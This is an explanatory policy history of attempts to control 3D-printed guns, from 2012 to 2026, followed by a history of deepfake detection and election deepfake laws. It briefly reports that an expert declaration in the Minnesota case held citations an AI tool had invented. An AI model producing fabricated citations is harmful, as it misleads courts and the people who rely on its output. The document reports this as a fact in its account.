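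Registration was cheap, but the federal grants cost $500 million. If the equipment would halve the damage from a stadium attack that would otherwise cost $2 billion, the break-even probability is $500 million divided by 0.5 × $2 billion, or 50 percent. The grants would therefore pay for themselves on attacks alone only if the chance of such an attack during the life of the equipment were at least 50 percent. That is a high threshold, and the spending is much easier to justify if the same radars and trained officers also work routinely at prisons and airports.

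## 3D-printed guns and the attempts to control files, parts and printers, 2012 to 2026

3D-printed guns worried officials because they seemed to need no manufacturer for regulators to control. With drones, regulators can order the manufacturer to add a transmitter. In 2012 Cody Wilson, a law student at the University of Texas, founded Defense Distributed to design a gun that anyone could download and print. On 5 May 2013 the group posted files on its website for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made almost entirely of plastic.

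Politicians moved to ban printed guns within hours, according to Digital Trends' *3D-printed gun schematics surface on BitTorrent after takedown order*. They feared that plastic guns would pass through metal detectors, and that people gun shops would turn away could make them at home without a background check or serial number.

### The order to take the files down

On 8 May the State Department demanded that Wilson remove the files, relying on export rules that forbid sending "technical data" about listed weapons abroad without permission. Foreigners could read the files on his public website. *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited*, an article from the University of North Carolina's law school, reports that the order covered the Liberator and nine other gun parts, and that people had downloaded the pistol's files more than 100,000 times in two days.

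Wilson took the files down, but the department's letter called for removing them from public access altogether. He told *Forbes* that this "might be an impossible standard", according to Smithsonian magazine's *3-D Printed Gun Plans Are Going to Be on the Internet*. Copies were already on file-sharing networks, and Latin Post (2013) found the files on a service based in New Zealand. The department told Wilson to treat the files as controlled until it had made a final decision, which took about two years.

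Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued in May 2015. In 2016 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the order while the case went on. The court gave more weight to national defence than to the company's temporary loss, and did not rule on free speech. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in January 2018 (Certpool, *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al.*).

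In June 2018 the government settled a case it was winning, agreeing to let the files go online and to pay almost $40,000 of the other side's legal costs. The Trump administration already planned to move most ordinary guns from the State Department's export list to the Commerce Department's, which has looser rules. Wilson announced that the files would return on 1 August. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued, and on 31 July Robert Lasnik, a federal judge in Seattle, blocked the release, then issued a longer injunction in August. Defense Distributed spent that autumn mailing the files to customers on USB drives.

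Lasnik ruled in November 2019 that the State Department had not properly explained why it reversed its position. The administration published the move to Commerce as a formal rule two months later. Lasnik blocked the part dealing with gun files, but an appeals court overruled him in April 2021, holding that Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions.

Commerce therefore controls the files now. Anyone who posts a printer-ready file for a listed gun on the open internet needs an export licence. Giving the same file to another American inside the country requires no federal licence. Since 2020, Defense Distributed has published its files with a screening system that turns away people abroad and unlicensed people in New Jersey, according to the Third Circuit's 2026 opinion in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. By then other designers were publishing better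 guns, which people could find without Wilson's website.

### Whether a gun file is speech

New Jersey had gone further than the federal government. In July 2018 its attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed if it kept publishing files for the state's residents. That November the legislature made it a crime to give printable gun files to anyone in the state who is not a registered or licensed manufacturer.

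Defense Distributed argues that a file is information that people can read, study and change, like a paper blueprint, and that the state can punish the act of using it to make an illegal gun. Some judges accepted a similar argument in the 1990s, when the government used the same export rules to stop a mathematician from publishing encryption code.

A printer-ready file works more like a machine part than a pamphlet, because a person can print it without reading any of it, and the state objects to what it makes, not to any idea in it. The Third Circuit accepted that distinction in February 2026. The judges wrote that the First Amendment protects some code, but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use."

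The Third Circuit did not decide which kind of code Defense Distributed publishes. The company's complaint had lumped together printer-ready files, design files and plain text documents about gun law, and the company chose not to say more about each when the trial judge invited it to. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier* (2026), by lawyers on the gun-control side, makes the ruling sound more final than it is, since a company that explained how people read and discuss its files might do better.

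Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". Edwards (2026) reported in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* that the Court told New Jersey in September to respond. The petition remains pending, and the order doesn't mean the Court will take the case. The parties have spent much of the eight years since the first letter arguing over whether judges in Texas or New Jersey should hear the case.

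### Metal detectors and false alarms

Congress had already banned undetectable guns in 1988, after the plastic-framed Austrian Glock pistol caused a scare about guns that airport machines couldn't detect, though most of the Glock's weight is steel. The Undetectable Firearms Act bans any gun that is harder for a metal detector to find than a test object containing 3.7 ounces of steel, and any gun whose major parts don't show up properly on an airport X-ray.

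Congress renewed the Undetectable Firearms Act in 1998, 2003, 2013 and 2024, and it now expires in 2031. The 2013 renewal came seven months after the release of Cody Wilson's Liberator pistol. Wilson had complied with the law by adding a removable block of steel, so some Democrats wanted to require metal parts that the owner couldn't remove. Republicans blocked the change, and Congress renewed the old text on the day it was due to lapse.

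Collingridge would probably have liked the expiry date, but it achieved little, since every renewal except the one in 2024 came too close to the deadline for debate. No one is known to have used a printed gun to get past a metal detector and attack someone. In July 2013 Israeli television reporters carried a printed pistol, without ammunition, into parliament and sat near the prime minister, an informal red-team test that the building's security failed. In August 2016 screeners at Reno airport in Nevada found a loaded printed revolver in a passenger's hand luggage. Its cartridges were metal.

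Police preparing for printed guns could also mistake harmless objects for gun parts. In October 2013 Greater Manchester Police announced that a raid had turned up what might be Britain's first printed gun parts, a trigger and a magazine. Within hours, people who owned the same model of printer pointed out that both were spare parts for the printer. The force had told the press before asking anyone who used one. A single contact in a local hobby club would probably have prevented the mistake.

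### Which part of a gun counts as the gun

American federal law counts both a complete gun and its frame or receiver alone as firearms. The frame or receiver holds the firing mechanism, and on most pistols it is the piece with the grip. A licensed seller must put a serial number on it and check the buyer's background. Federal law lets people order the barrel, slide and trigger by post, much like car parts.

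This definition is why the printed guns that police now find look little like the Liberator. Their makers print the controlled part and buy the rest in metal. Britain and the European Union also control barrels and other parts that take the force of the shot, so a printed frame is less useful to a criminal there.

The same definition created a market in kits. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) had long held that a frame did not legally count as one until it was nearly finished. Firms such as Polymer80, in Nevada, sold unfinished frames with all the other parts, and buyers completed the guns at home. Police call a privately made firearm without a serial number a ghost gun, whether it comes from a kit or a printer.

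In August 2022, an ATF rule began treating kits that buyers can readily turn into working guns as firearms, which need serial numbers and background checks. The rule soon faced a legal challenge, which Barros Farrar describes in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, written for the Syracuse University law review. A Texas judge struck the rule down in 2023, but the Supreme Court kept it in force during the appeal.

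In *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, decided in March 2025, the Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that people use words like "weapon" for unfinished objects when their purpose is clear, as they might call an unassembled flat-pack a table. His example was a Polymer80 kit that a first-time user had turned into a gun in 21 minutes. The Court held only that the rule was lawful for at least some kits and frames, so sellers of less complete products could still sue.

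Regulators can control kits at the point of sale, much as they can with synthetic DNA, because a few firms ship them and each sale leaves a record. But a person who prints a frame for their own use buys nothing that the rule covers.

### How many ghost guns came from printers

Police sent the ATF about 1,600 suspected ghost guns for tracing in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, according to ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026). Stateline's *More states restrict 3D-printed firearms* puts the total for those seven years at about 92,700 and links the guns to 1,692 homicide-related offences and 4,106 other violent crimes. Part of the rise comes from better reporting, since many forces once saw no point in asking the ATF to trace a gun with no serial number.

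California has had more ghost guns than any other state. Its police recovered more than 10,000 in 2021. Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026), based on a release from the governor's office, reports that recoveries fell 17 percent in 2025 and are down 37 percent since 2021.

The federal count does not separate printed guns from kits, a serious gap given how many laws now deal with printers. The best local evidence suggests that kits dominated until recently. In 2020 the District of Columbia sued Polymer80 and said that more than 80 percent of the ghost guns its police had recovered were made with the company's parts. Everytown for Gun Safety, a gun-control group, later asked police in about 20 American cities how many printed guns they had recovered. The total rose from a little over 30 in 2020 to 325 in 2024.

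The 325 guns would be a little over 1 percent of the national count for 2023. The true share must be higher, because those cities are only part of the country and officers don't always recognise a printed frame. But even if the share were several times higher, guns made from kits would still be far more common. The number of printed guns grew tenfold in four years from a very small start.

### Devices that make pistols fire automatically

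A small part, often called a switch, can make some semi-automatic pistols keep firing while the shooter holds the trigger. Federal law treats the part itself as a machine gun, so unlicensed possession was already a serious crime before anyone printed one. The ATF recovered 658 conversion devices in 2019 and 5,816 in 2023. Many are metal, bought online and mailed from China, and no published data show how many were printed.

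Few people talked about this use in 2013. Home printers are far better suited to it than to making a whole pistol, because the part is tiny and cheap and the rest of the gun comes from a factory.

*Governor Newsom Signs First-In-The-Nation Legislation to Close DIY Machine Gun Loophole* (Office of Assemblymember Jesse Gabriel, 2025) announced that California would ban the sale of certain pistols that are easy to convert into machine guns. Glock said the same month that it would replace most of its models with a redesigned series. Maryland, Connecticut and New York have since passed similar rules. As with the immobiliser rule, these changes don't affect older products already in circulation, in this case millions of pistols.

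### Attacks, and countries with strict gun laws

On 9 October 2019 a far-right gunman tried to force his way into a synagogue in Halle, Germany, during Yom Kippur. The door held, and he killed two people nearby. He had made his guns at home, mostly from metal with some printed parts, and wanted to prove that such weapons worked, but they jammed repeatedly. German law had probably kept him from getting better guns, so the attack is some evidence that strict laws still save lives even when a determined person can build a gun.

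American lawmakers most often cite the killing of Brian Thompson, chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in Manhattan on 4 December 2024. Police say the gun was probably 3D-printed. They arrested a suspect in Pennsylvania five days later, after a McDonald's worker recognised him from published photographs. They said the pistol he was carrying had a printed frame and a metal slide. The lack of a serial number evidently did little to slow the search. Serial numbers matter more in ordinary shootings, where police have a gun but no photograph of the suspect.

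Printed guns have turned up in many countries where legal guns are hard to get. A Japanese court jailed a man in 2014 for making them, and a London student pleaded guilty in 2019 in what police believed was Britain's first conviction for printing one. In June 2023 Canadian police seized about 440 guns, some 70 of them printed pistols, in raids across eight provinces. A printer is more useful to a criminal in such places than in the United States, where stolen guns are plentiful. But people can also make guns without a printer, as did the man who killed Shinzo Abe, Japan's former prime minister, in July 2022.

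### Suing the people who publish files

On 6 February 2026 California and San Francisco sued the Gatalog Foundation, a company called CTRLPew and three men. The California Attorney General's *Ghost Gun Crackdown* (2026) accuses them of distributing code for printed guns, conversion devices and large magazines to people with no licence to make them. The complaint lists more than 150 designs, according to *California Sues 2A Activists for Unlawfully Distributing Computer Code* (2026) on the gun-rights site Bearing Arms. Bloomberg Law's *California AG Sues Florida Company Over ‘Ghost Gun’ Blueprints* (2026) reported that state investigators built a working pistol from the defendants' files, which is useful evidence against the claim that the files are only for discussion.

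Florida-based CTRLPew countersued within a week. Bloomberg Government's *Bonta 'Ghost Gun' Blueprint Suit Draws First Amendment Challenge* (2026) quotes its argument that its guides and design files are "expressive works and technical instructions". The company has evidently learned from the New Jersey case, where the judges wanted to hear about expression. In October San Diego County sued a different kind of company, Polymaker, which makes the plastic that printers use, over marketing that the county linked to printed guns. Edwards's *San Diego County Sues Filament Maker Over Its 2A Ties* (2026) is hostile to that suit.

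If California wins, it can collect penalties and may close the best-organised sites. It can't recall copies, for the same reason the State Department couldn't in 2013. The new suits improve on the department's order by also targeting people who promote the files and help users with them, since beginners depend heavily on that help.

### How a printer would refuse to print a gun

Other states have turned to regulating the printers themselves. New York's governor signed the first such law on 27 May 2026. Under the definitions in New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), an algorithm would check each file before printing and block the job if it determines that the file would produce a gun or an illegal gun part. The law also covers machines that cut parts out of a solid block.

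The software needs examples to make that decision. New York may build a library of gun files, including scans of guns that police have seized, and share it with printer makers and approved experts. The software would compare the shape in each new file with the library and reject anything too similar. ABC News quotes an employee of Physna, which sells shape-matching software, who says the technology is mature and ready for this use.

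The main objection is that a part's shape does not show what it is for. In *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026), the 3D-printing news site Fabbaloo asks how software could tell a gun barrel from a tube, or a real weapon from a replica. Photocopiers can block copies of banknotes because central banks print a pattern on the notes for the machines to detect, but nobody puts such a pattern in gun files.

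Gun parts would also be a tiny fraction of what people print, so even an accurate filter would mostly stop innocent jobs. Suppose that printers in a state run 200,000 jobs a day and 20 of them are gun parts. A filter that catches 90 percent of gun parts and wrongly rejects 0.5 percent of everything else would stop 18 gun parts and about 1,000 harmless objects:

0.90 × 20 = 18, and 0.005 × 199,980 ≈ 1,000

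Even a tenth of that error rate would mean about 100 harmless jobs stopped each day. A DNA supplier can ask a specialist to review a doubtful order, but home printers have no such reviewer, and sending files to one would let someone outside the house see what people print. *We Can Still Stop California's 3D Printer Surveillance Scheme* (2026), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects to California's bill on those grounds.

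Users can also bypass the check. Many hobbyists build printers from open designs and install their own software, and about 3 million printers were already in use worldwide by 2026. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, told the Associated Press that criminals would alter designs or take their printing elsewhere. His association supports the New York and California measures, though he said of them that "it's not going to work".

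Supporters fairly reply that a measure can be worth having even if it doesn't stop experts. Barros Farrar describes them as betting that an obstacle will put off most would-be gun makers. The bet is most plausible for a teenager with a shop-bought printer. Stateline reports that police in Maryland found a printer and several guns at the homes of two high school students who had brought guns to school. The bet is least plausible for dealers, who make guns in quantity and would buy an older machine.

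### How far each measure has got

| | New York | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Part of the 2026 budget law | AB 2047 | HB 2321 |
| Position | Signed 27 May 2026 | Signed 26 September 2026 | Died 12 March 2026 |
| Who would set the standard | An expert working group, then the state | ASTM International, then the state | The bill itself |
| Start of the sales rule | 2029 at the earliest | No fixed date | Would have been July 2027 |
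| What could stop it | A finding that blocking isn't feasible | No ASTM standard by July 2029 | |

Washington State's *HB 2321* would have set the most demanding test for blocking software, requiring it to reject gun parts reliably and to defeat "a user with significant technical skill". No existing product is known to do that, and the bill never left committee.

California's bill was almost as strict at first. According to CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), earlier versions would have created an official list of approved printers, banned the sale of any others from 2029 and made it a crime to disable the gun-blocking software in order to make guns. The version that passed dropped all three provisions. From July 2027, the state's Justice Department must check every three months whether ASTM International, a private technical standards body, has published a standard for gun-blocking technology.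 If it has, the department has two years to write its own rules. The department can stop checking if ASTM hasn't published a standard by 1 July 2029.

The law could therefore end without ever affecting a printer. *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that printers people already own are exempt in any case. Making the law conditional is a reasonable way to legislate about technology that may not work, and it follows Collingridge's advice. New York's feasibility clause works the same way, except that its experts can revisit the question later. The drawback is that a legislature can announce a ban on gun-printing while leaving the difficult question of feasibility to a committee.

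Laws against printing guns have moved faster. Stateline counts six states that tightened their rules in the first half of 2026 and at least eight, plus the District of Columbia, that specifically outlaw printed guns. Colorado's ban took effect on 1 July. Its sponsors dropped a proposed ban on sharing the files before the governor signed, according to The Firearm Blog's *Colorado Governor Signs Ban on 3D-Printed Firearms Into Law*. New Jersey, by contrast, made it illegal for unlicensed people even to possess the files.

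### Did any of it work?

Printed guns were rare in police counts until about 2020, seven years after the State Department's order. They were rare because the Liberator was a poor weapon, not because of the order, since the pistol's files were available throughout those years to anyone who looked. Police in New South Wales printed two in May 2013 to test them, and one blew apart when they fired it. Printed guns spread after printers became cheap and reliable and hobbyists had published better designs, many of them anonymously. The order may have kept gun files off respectable websites, though some of those had started removing them before it arrived.

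The case for the kit rule is stronger. The number of suspected ghost guns that police sent to the ATF rose by about a third between 2021 and 2022, from more than 19,000 to about 25,800, but by only about 7 percent in the year after the rule took effect. Polymer80 stopped trading in 2024, though it had also paid millions of dollars in lawsuit settlements and judgments. A rule aimed at a handful of sellers could plausibly have slowed the increase, because most buyers wanted a gun that was easy to put together and would not have made one from scratch.

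Other explanations fit the same numbers. Growth might have slowed anyway after the surge in gun buying and violence during the pandemic. California passed its own law on unfinished gun parts in 2022, so its decline can't be credited to the federal rule alone. Violence has also fallen generally. The governor's release reports that gun homicides in California fell 19 percent in 2025, slightly more than the 17 percent fall in ghost guns. A general decline in shootings could account for the whole drop in ghost guns that year.

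The fall in ghost gun recoveries before 2025 looks like more promising evidence that the rules worked. If recoveries fell 37 percent between 2021 and 2025, including a 17 percent fall in 2025 alone, they had already fallen about 24 percent by 2024 (0.63 ÷ 0.83 = 0.76). To credit the rules with that earlier fall, researchers would need to show that ghost guns fell as a share of all crime guns, and fell first in the states that restricted kits first.

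The rule may also have pushed some people from kits to printers. The rise in printed guns in Everytown's cities overlaps with the years when kits became harder to buy, but cheap printers would have produced much the same pattern even without the rule. Any such shift is still modest. The tenfold rise amounts to about 300 more printed guns a year in about 20 cities, while California alone has thousands fewer ghost guns a year.

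### The four tests

The forecast was right that people would make guns at home to avoid background checks, but for most of a decade it was wrong about nearly everything else. Politicians feared plastic guns at airports. Police instead found metal guns on plastic frames, which are easy to detect but hard to trace, and most of them came from kits that companies sold openly. The fear of printed guns would have seemed like a false alarm in 2018, but it has become more accurate over time.

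The State Department acted within three days of the release of the Liberator files, but they had been copied in less than two. The Undetectable Firearms Act was in place 25 years before the Liberator and has applied to almost no cases. Kits were much easier to regulate, but the federal rule on them arrived in 2022, about five years after recoveries began to rise sharply. No state yet has an enforceable printer-blocking rule.

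Controls on files have shown no measurable effect. Controls on kits probably reduced the number of ghost guns, though nobody has properly measured by how much. This difference fits the idea of a control point, because a kit seller has an address, a stock of parts and customers who need them, while a file has none of these once a thousand people hold it.

Trying to control the files led to years of litigation in at least four courts and a settlement that the government paid for. It also left unresolved a free speech question that affects much more than guns. The kit rule mostly burdened hobbyists, who can still build guns if they pass a background check. Printer-blocking requirements would impose costs on schools, small firms and everyone else who buys a printer, and their benefit depends on how many crime guns are really made on printers. New York's law also requires police to report each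 printed gun they recover, according to *As California Debates AB 2047, New York’s Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns*, an article on the industry site 3DPrint.com. This reporting costs little and would have been worth requiring in 2013.

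## Deepfake detectors and election laws, 2016 to 2026

Deepfakes, like printed guns, are made with software that nobody can recall once people have copied it. The word dates from late 2017, when a Reddit user calling himself "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos with actresses' faces swapped in. Sexual images and fraud became the main criminal uses, but much of the early preparation was for elections. Governments and companies paid for software to detect fakes, and American states passed laws against deceptive videos of candidates.

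### How deepfakes and detectors work

The first face swaps used an encoder, a program that shrinks a picture of a face to a short list of numbers capturing its expression, angle and lighting. A second program, the decoder, rebuilds the face from those numbers. The forger trains one encoder on pictures of two people and a separate decoder for each person. The forger then runs a video of the first person through the encoder and the second person's decoder, which produces the second person's face with the first person's expressions.

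Newer generators can make a video without starting from an existing one. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from pictures, and after enough training it can turn pure noise into a clip that matches a written description. Voice-cloning software needs only a short recording of a person, sometimes under a minute long, to read out any text in their voice.

A detector is usually a classifier. Its developers train it on thousands of labelled real and fake examples until it scores the fakes higher, without specifying which features it should use. It may learn to detect blurred edges around a swapped face, or faint patterns that one generator leaves in the pixels. It may also learn irrelevant features. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a widely used collection of generated images in which differences in compression and resolution helped reveal which images were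 fake.

Detectors trained like this have the same problem as the car alarm and the quick-setting foam. The detectors become less accurate when a new generator appears, because its fakes lack the flaws the detectors were trained to spot. In 2018 researchers at the University at Albany reported that people in deepfakes rarely blinked, and fakes that blinked turned up within weeks.

### MediFor, SemaFor and the Detection Challenge

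The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, started its Media Forensics programme, MediFor, in 2016, before the term "deepfake" existed. The programme covered all kinds of doctored pictures and videos. DARPA's *Media Forensics* describes the tools of the time as fragile and able to check only some aspects of a file. One team received $4.4 million over four years, according to Purdue University's *System might detect doctored images and videos for the military* (2016).

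MediFor's prototypes combined many detectors into a single "integrity score", so that an analyst with thousands of files could start with the most doubtful ones. GovCIO Media's *DARPA Launches New Programs to Detect Falsified Media* reports that the agency also modelled how particular public figures, such as the president, move their heads and faces, so that an analyst could compare a suspect video with the real person's movements. This depends less on flaws in the generator, but it works only for people who appear in plenty of genuine footage.

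In March 2021, DARPA chose the teams for the follow-on programme, Semantic Forensics, or SemaFor (DARPA, 2021). SemaFor looked for mistakes of meaning, such as mismatched earrings or a photograph that doesn't fit its news story. In 2024, DARPA published a catalogue of SemaFor's open-source tools and launched a series of public contests in detecting AI-made images (DARPA, 2024). A year later it arranged for an outside safety institute to run the contests (DARPA, *Furthering deepfake defenses*). In May 2025, almost nine years after MediFor began, DARPA contracted Aptima to turn the research into products (Biometric Update, *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge*).

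Facebook ran the best-known public test, the Deepfake Detection Challenge, with Microsoft, Amazon and several universities. It hired actors, made more than 100,000 clips and offered $1 million in prizes. Between December 2019 and March 2020, 2,114 teams took part, according to the survey *Countering Malicious DeepFakes* (2021).

The best entry on the public test scored 82.56 percent. On a hidden set of 10,000 videos, which included real-world material that entrants had never seen, the best score was 65.18 percent. The two scores belong to different entries, though people often describe them as a drop in one model's score. Selim Seferbekov, who won on the hidden set, had been fourth on the public one, and the runner-up had been 37th.

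Entrants in the DeepFake Detection Challenge had to estimate how likely each video was to be fake. Lower scores were better, and the scoring penalized confident mistakes. Answering "50 percent" every time would score 0.69. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) reports that 60 percent of submissions matched or beat that score on the hidden set, so the other 40 percent scored worse than an entrant with no detector could have.

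### Detectors on fakes in circulation

More recent tests use fakes that people actually shared. Most measure performance by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested free, publicly available detectors on fakes that circulated during 2024 and found that many did no better than guessing. AUC, a measure of how well a detector separates fakes from real media, fell by an average of 50 percent for video, 48 percent for audio and 45 percent for images compared with results on the academic collections researchers had first used to test the detectors.

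Paid products did better on this material, with the leading commercial detector right 82 percent of the time, according to *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025). Free models retrained on recent fakes had reached 61 to 69 percent, but the three researchers raised one of the simplest to 81 percent by tuning it more carefully. Detectors can evidently catch up, but only after someone has collected the new fakes, which may be too late in an election.

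For *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) made more than 500,000 fake images and found that fewer than half of the detectors they tested had an AUC above 0.6. Compressing an image, as messaging apps routinely do, could make detection much worse.

The 2026 papers describe the same gap. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* argues that detectors keep scoring higher on standard tests without improving as much on the fakes that matter. *DF26*, a collection of invented public speeches made with generators such as Google's Veo 3.1, was created because older collections no longer resemble what people can produce.

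Even 82 percent is less useful than it sounds. Suppose an election office checks 1,000 suspicious clips, 50 of them are fake, and the detector is right about 82 percent of the fakes and 82 percent of the real clips. It flags

0.82 × 50 = 41 fakes, and 0.18 × 950 = 171 real clips

Fewer than one in five flagged clips is then a fake, and the detector misses nine fakes. The 171 genuine clips it wrongly flags matter because each error gives a politician grounds to dismiss a real recording.

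### Marking files at the source

Provenance marking avoids the contest between deepfake generators and detectors by recording where a file came from. Under C2PA, the main technical standard, a camera or an AI generator attaches a signed record of how it made the file. The signature stops matching if someone alters the file without adding to the record. Some firms instead hide a watermark in the picture or sound. Google said in May 2025 that it had put its watermark, SynthID, into more than 10 billion items.

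The marks don't reliably reach viewers. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded a marked AI video to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told users anything about its origin, and it did so where few would look. Signed records can also be wrong. Nikon suspended its signing service in September 2025 after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign an image that wasn't authentic. Generators that people run on their own computers can leave marks out altogether, so a missing mark doesn't show that a file is authentic. People can use these generators to avoid marking, just as they can avoid DNA screening by ordering from a supplier that doesn't screen.

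Several governments now require marking, but none of their rules was in force for the 2024 elections. China's took effect in September 2025. From 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act requires companies to make AI output machine-detectable and people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to give companies until 2 December to mark the output of generators already on the market. California's deadline for large AI companies was also 2 August 2026. From January 2027 the state will require big platforms to show users any provenance data, and from 2028 it will require makers of new cameras and phones to offer marking.

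### The forecast and the first laws

In 2018 the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron warned that someone could release a forged video of a candidate too close to an election for anyone to disprove it. This became the danger to elections that legislators feared most. The House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on deepfakes in June 2019. A few weeks earlier, a video of Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, had spread widely after someone slowed it down, without using AI, to make her sound drunk.

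Texas acted first, with a law that took effect on 1 September 2019. It criminalised making a deepfake video and causing its publication within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The penalty was up to a year in jail and a $4,000 fine. California followed in October with a law that let candidates sue over deceptive recordings distributed within 60 days of an election. The legislature later extended that law's expiry date.

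By June 2026 more than 30 states had laws that apply to AI in political advertising, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. Most of these states require a label. Some, including Texas and Maryland, ban realistic impersonation intended to deceive voters, and others let people sue over the use of their face or voice. In most states the candidate has to bring the case.

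There is no federal equivalent. The Federal Election Commission decided in September 2024 not to write a rule on AI, saying that the existing ban on campaigns misrepresenting each other already applied. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed AI labels for broadcast political ads in July 2024 but did not adopt a final rule.

### What the courts did to the laws

California replaced its cautious 2019 approach with much broader laws in 2024, partly in reaction to a parody. Christopher Kohls had posted a fake campaign advertisement that used a clone of Kamala Harris's voice to mock her. The governor said such videos should be illegal, and Kohls sued.

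He won his challenges to both new laws. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes. The court held that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for their users' posts (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655*, 2025). AB 2839 let anyone who received a deceptive video sue over it. Judge John Mendez accepted that the state had a compelling interest in fair elections but ruled that the law restricted far more speech than necessary (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Kohls v. Bonta*, 2025). The law also punished fakes that hurt a candidate but allowed fakes that flattered one.

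A federal judge struck down Hawaii's election deepfake law on 30 January 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling. Hawaii's expert had agreed that teaching voters to spot fakes would help, and objected mainly that it would cost more than a ban. The judge replied that a state can't restrict speech to save money. Wiley's alert attributes the California and Hawaii defeats to missing exemptions for satire, but California's law did exempt satire that carried a disclaimer, and both rulings rested on broader grounds.

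The rulings make it difficult to prepare early when the feared harm consists of speech. Defamation and fraud laws survive because they normally require actual harm, whereas the Hawaii judge objected that the deepfake law required only a "speculative and unquantifiable" risk of harm. A legislature that restricts speech before it has proof of harm may therefore lose in court.

Other laws have lasted longer. Minnesota's 2023 law makes it a crime to spread a deepfake within 90 days of an election without the consent of the person shown. On 9 February 2026 an appeals court refused to suspend it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026). The court didn't decide whether the law violates free speech, and the challenge continues. The state's expert on misinformation filed a declaration with citations that an AI tool had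 invented. The judge found that this damaged the credibility of the whole document, according to *Kohls v. Ellison* by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, whose lawyers represent the challengers.

In September 2026 another federal judge stopped Montana from enforcing its AI campaign ad law against a former legislator and his political committee, who wanted to run AI-made ads that autumn. The order protects only them, though the headline of Lutey (2026), *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*, suggests a broader ruling.

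### The New Hampshire robocall

The American case closest to the forecast came on 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary. Thousands of voters received a call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant working for one of Biden's rivals, had paid a magician from New Orleans $150 to make the recording. Kramer later said he wanted to draw attention to the danger of AI.

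Phone companies traced the calls back through the network, and within about two weeks the state's attorney general had named the Texas company that placed them. Pindrop, a voice security company, identified the software behind the clone within days. This is probably the best public example of a detector helping an investigation.

The authorities had almost no law written for the purpose, but they mostly managed with existing ones. On 8 February the FCC ruled that cloned voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on robocalls, which made such calls illegal without the recipient's consent. It fined Kramer $6 million that September for disguising the number the calls came from, and a phone company that carried them paid $1 million. New Hampshire charged Kramer with 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate. A jury acquitted him of all charges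 in June 2025, and he said he wouldn't pay the fine. Biden had won the primary easily, although his name wasn't on the ballot.

### Counting deepfakes in the 2024 elections

Several groups counted AI fakes in that year's elections, and most found fewer than they had expected. Britain's Alan Turing Institute identified 16 viral cases during the country's general election and 11 across the EU and French elections. The News Literacy Project, an American education charity, found AI in about 6 percent of roughly 1,000 pieces of election misinformation. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the election misinformation its fact-checkers rated. Meta had a reason to report a low number, and all three counts miss fakes that nobody noticed.

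Two Princeton computer scientists, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world. They found that half had no deceptive purpose and judged that the makers of the rest could have produced something similar cheaply without AI. PolitiFact similarly found that many viral fakes in the United States were real footage misleadingly edited with ordinary tools.

The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body, found that generative AI was used in more than 80 percent of the competitive national elections it studied in 2024. It counted any use, including by campaigns openly making their own material, so its figure can be consistent with the lower ones.

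PolitiFact also describes politicians dismissing real videos and photographs as AI-generated. Donald Trump did so with a montage of his own gaffes and photographs of a crowd at a Harris rally. Chesney and Citron had predicted this too, and called it the "liar's dividend". In later survey experiments, falsely calling reports of a scandal misinformation helped politicians when the reports were written but did little when they were on video.

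### Elections in 2025 and the American midterms of 2026

Fakes timed for the last days before a vote did appear in 2025. The night before a Buenos Aires city election in May, a fake video showed former president Mauricio Macri withdrawing his party's leading candidate. The party came third. In October, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly pulling out of the race. She won with 63 percent of the vote. Macri's party was already in trouble and Connolly was already well ahead, so neither result shows much about what a fake could do in a close race.

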